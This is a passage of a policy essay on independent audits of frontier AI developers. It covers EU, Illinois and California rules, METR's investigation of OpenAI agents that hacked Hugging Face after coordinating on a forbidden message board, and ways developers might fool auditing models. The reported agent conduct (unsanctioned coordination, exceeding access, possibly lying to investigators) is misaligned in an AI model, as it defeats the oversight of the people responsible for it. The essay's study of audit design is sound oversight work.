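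Under these rules the Commission alone sets the terms of access, and its decision specifies the tools, components, conditions and time limit. It can require access as broad as that of the provider's own employees, and it can set minimum speeds, which would stop a developer from hindering the agent with a slow file server. A provider may object that an outside expert lacks independence or competence, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider proves the problem "manifestly and unequivocally". The rules contain no procedure for objecting to the software an expert uses, so a provider that distrusted an auditing agent's model would have to object some other way.

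The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This prevents the provider from rehearsing for the evaluation, but it conflicts with designs like Rowstron's, in which the developer signs every tool call. Without a log, the developer could not show that the agent exceeded its mandate. An encrypted log that only a third party can open would preserve this evidence while keeping the evaluation confidential.

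Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents those findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted under a confidentiality agreement, except for the Commission's internal documents. It is unclear whether an auditing agent's reasoning log would count as an internal document. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or longer if an investigation interrupts the period, which suggests keeping an audit's records sealed for at least that long.

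The question about written reasoning might still cause a dispute. The regulation's examples of access include model weights and hosting infrastructure but not training logs. A provider could argue that graders' logs are outside an evaluation of the model, and the Commission could answer that employees can read them.

Staffing is another limit, and a practical reason to want an auditing agent. Days before the powers took effect, the evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It requested information, which is a much milder step than demanding access to a model.

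Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), companies with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses the auditor, which must be free of certain conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted version.

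The Illinois audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which includes following the safety framework it must publish. An auditor would have a clear reason to ask about written reasoning only if the framework promised not to train on it. The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's 3% penalty would be $300 million.

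California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's amended equivalent require no independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the California law relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets government bodies verify what they report. But California has started to regulate auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on some of the legislation, describes two laws enacted in 2026. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered firms from conducting AI audits. Anyone who ran an auditing agent in California would presumably have to register. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

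At the federal level, there is mainly a promise, the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws.

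One such law may come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a subtitle on independent verification. The 2 June text was a discussion draft, with blanks for the bill's purpose and the committee that would consider it.

| Measure | Must the developer accept an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission decides on one | The Commission | In force |
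| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, from a register | Enacted in 2026 |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | The developer | Signed in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Not settled | Not settled | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

### What investigators accept without legal power

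METR's work shows what access an outside investigator can get with a developer's consent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, after coordinating on a message board they were not supposed to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

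OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and the investigators had seven agreed questions. The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026). METR could always describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

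METR stated at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text noted. Readers can therefore judge the redactions without seeing what OpenAI removed. Similarly, one of an auditing agent's permitted outputs could be "the developer withheld something that matters".

METR also widened its access by criticising the access it had. The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They questioned how OpenAI had built the datasets and noted in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. This worked because OpenAI wanted a credible report. A developer hiding a breach would have less reason to grant more access.

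METR's investigation had limits, though. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, after the period it covered, and no outsider has investigated that phase, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis. An overseer with a say in choosing the auditing model would surely have objected to this one.

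METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they admitted that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online version of the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader suggested that, after sufficiently serious incidents, the law should force companies to accept investigators with the kind of access US air-crash investigators have.

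METR's work at Anthropic has also covered selected parts of the company. METR's *Updates* include a three-week attempt in early 2026 to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and several reviews of single sections of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Should the developer have a veto?

Joint acceptance lets the developer veto its own auditor, which looks like the opposite of independence. The developer could use each choice about the model, question or folders to weaken the audit and cite confidentiality as the reason. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broad endorsement. The White House accord does not prevent this because it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and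 would gain from stricter rules, but METR's admission suggests that even an investigator that takes no fee depends on goodwill.

The usual reply is that confidential access depends on consent, so an overseer that insists on its own agent will get no records to read. This argument is close to decisive for rival states and also holds for voluntary audits like those under the accord, but it is weak where the law compels access. The Commission does not need a provider's agreement, so it would gain nothing in return for giving the provider a veto. The provider can fairly ask instead to examine the agent and check which version ran.

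Even where the developer's consent matters, its veto could be limited. If the sides followed the arms inspectors' split between certification and authentication, the developer would have a veto over what can leave the enclave and what the agent can change on the developer's systems, but not over how well the agent searches. Some choices affect both, since a larger budget lets the agent find more breaches but also exposes more files. The developer should have to give a specific reason for objecting to such a choice, and someone else should judge that reason.

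Another compromise would be to allow a limited number of rejections. Suppose the sides approve five models and will draw one at random, and the developer has privately found that it can fool two of them. The chance of drawing a model it can fool is 40%. If the developer may reject one model without giving a reason, it will reject one it cannot fool, which raises the chance to 50%. With unlimited rejections, the chance is 100%.

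### Who inspects under arms treaties

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, a research sprint paper published by Uppsala University, recorded who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more than two parties, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an outside body inspected in 21%.

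Institutional bodies ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but they carried out 9 of the 13 *challenge* verifications, which test a specific suspicion of a violation. They also tended to get access to whole areas, whereas states inspecting each other more often examined particular items in depth.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while building an international inspectorate for later. Their data fit that advice but do not test it, because they cover which arrangements states accepted, not which ones caught violations. The data also include only 13 challenge verifications, nearly all in large treaties, perhaps only because large treaties have institutions. The two-party pattern also involves each side inspecting the other, which a laboratory and its government do not do.

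Judging by the figures, an auditing agent may need different arrangements for routine audits and for accusations. Two states could run a jointly signed agent on each other's records every year. If one suspected the other of a hidden training run, it might be better for a standing body to choose the question, because the accused state would probably reject any question the accuser drafted.

### Breaking a deadlock

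What happens if talks fail affects how each side negotiates. A developer in breach has little reason to agree to a mandate if the fallback is no audit, and the overseer has no reason to compromise if its own draft takes effect automatically. The fallback should therefore be terms that neither side wrote.

A standards body could publish a *default configuration*, with tested models, standard questions and a filter on outputs. It would apply if the sides had not signed their own by a deadline. California's new working groups could conceivably write one. The companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to meet and set standards, but a default they wrote would in effect be the developer's draft. Developers can rehearse against a published default, so it should name a pool of models to draw from only after the records are sealed. Somebody also has to adapt the default to each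 company, because it won't cover details such as one company keeping its graders' inputs in a folder called "shared_eval".

A neutral arbiter can settle such details, as courts do in litigation. In large US lawsuits, the parties commonly negotiate a search protocol that specifies whose files to search, which terms or software to use, and how to sample the documents the search left out. A judge decides any points they can't agree on. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can also appoint its own expert. It may ask the parties for nominations, and each party may question the expert, but neither can veto the appointment.

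The arbiter could use *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits a complete draft and the arbiter must choose one unchanged. An extreme draft will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to move towards the middle. The arbiter would not need to see any secrets, since it could run both drafts on the invented training projects from the negotiations and compare the verdicts. Finding an arbiter is harder, because it needs technical skill and no ties to either side, and few candidates would qualify in a dispute between rival states. An arbiter hoping for future appointments may also favour whichever side appears before it more often. The sides should agree on a list of arbiters before any dispute and draw from it at random.

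Sending human inspectors is the slowest option and exposes the most secrets, so it is useful as a last resort because a developer would usually rather sign a reasonable configuration for the agent than face inspection. Inspectors can also do things the agent cannot, such as look for an undisclosed cluster. They could work as a clean team, as in company mergers. Between rival states, the threat of inspection works only if the treaty already gives inspectors a right of entry. If a state still turns them away, the dispute is then about the treaty rather than the audit.

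Many deadlocks will concern only part of an audit. If the sides agree on the question about graders but not the one about imitation, the agent can answer the first at once while an arbiter considers the second. The records stay hashed and sealed in the meantime, so a developer that prolongs the dispute can delay the answer but cannot alter the records.
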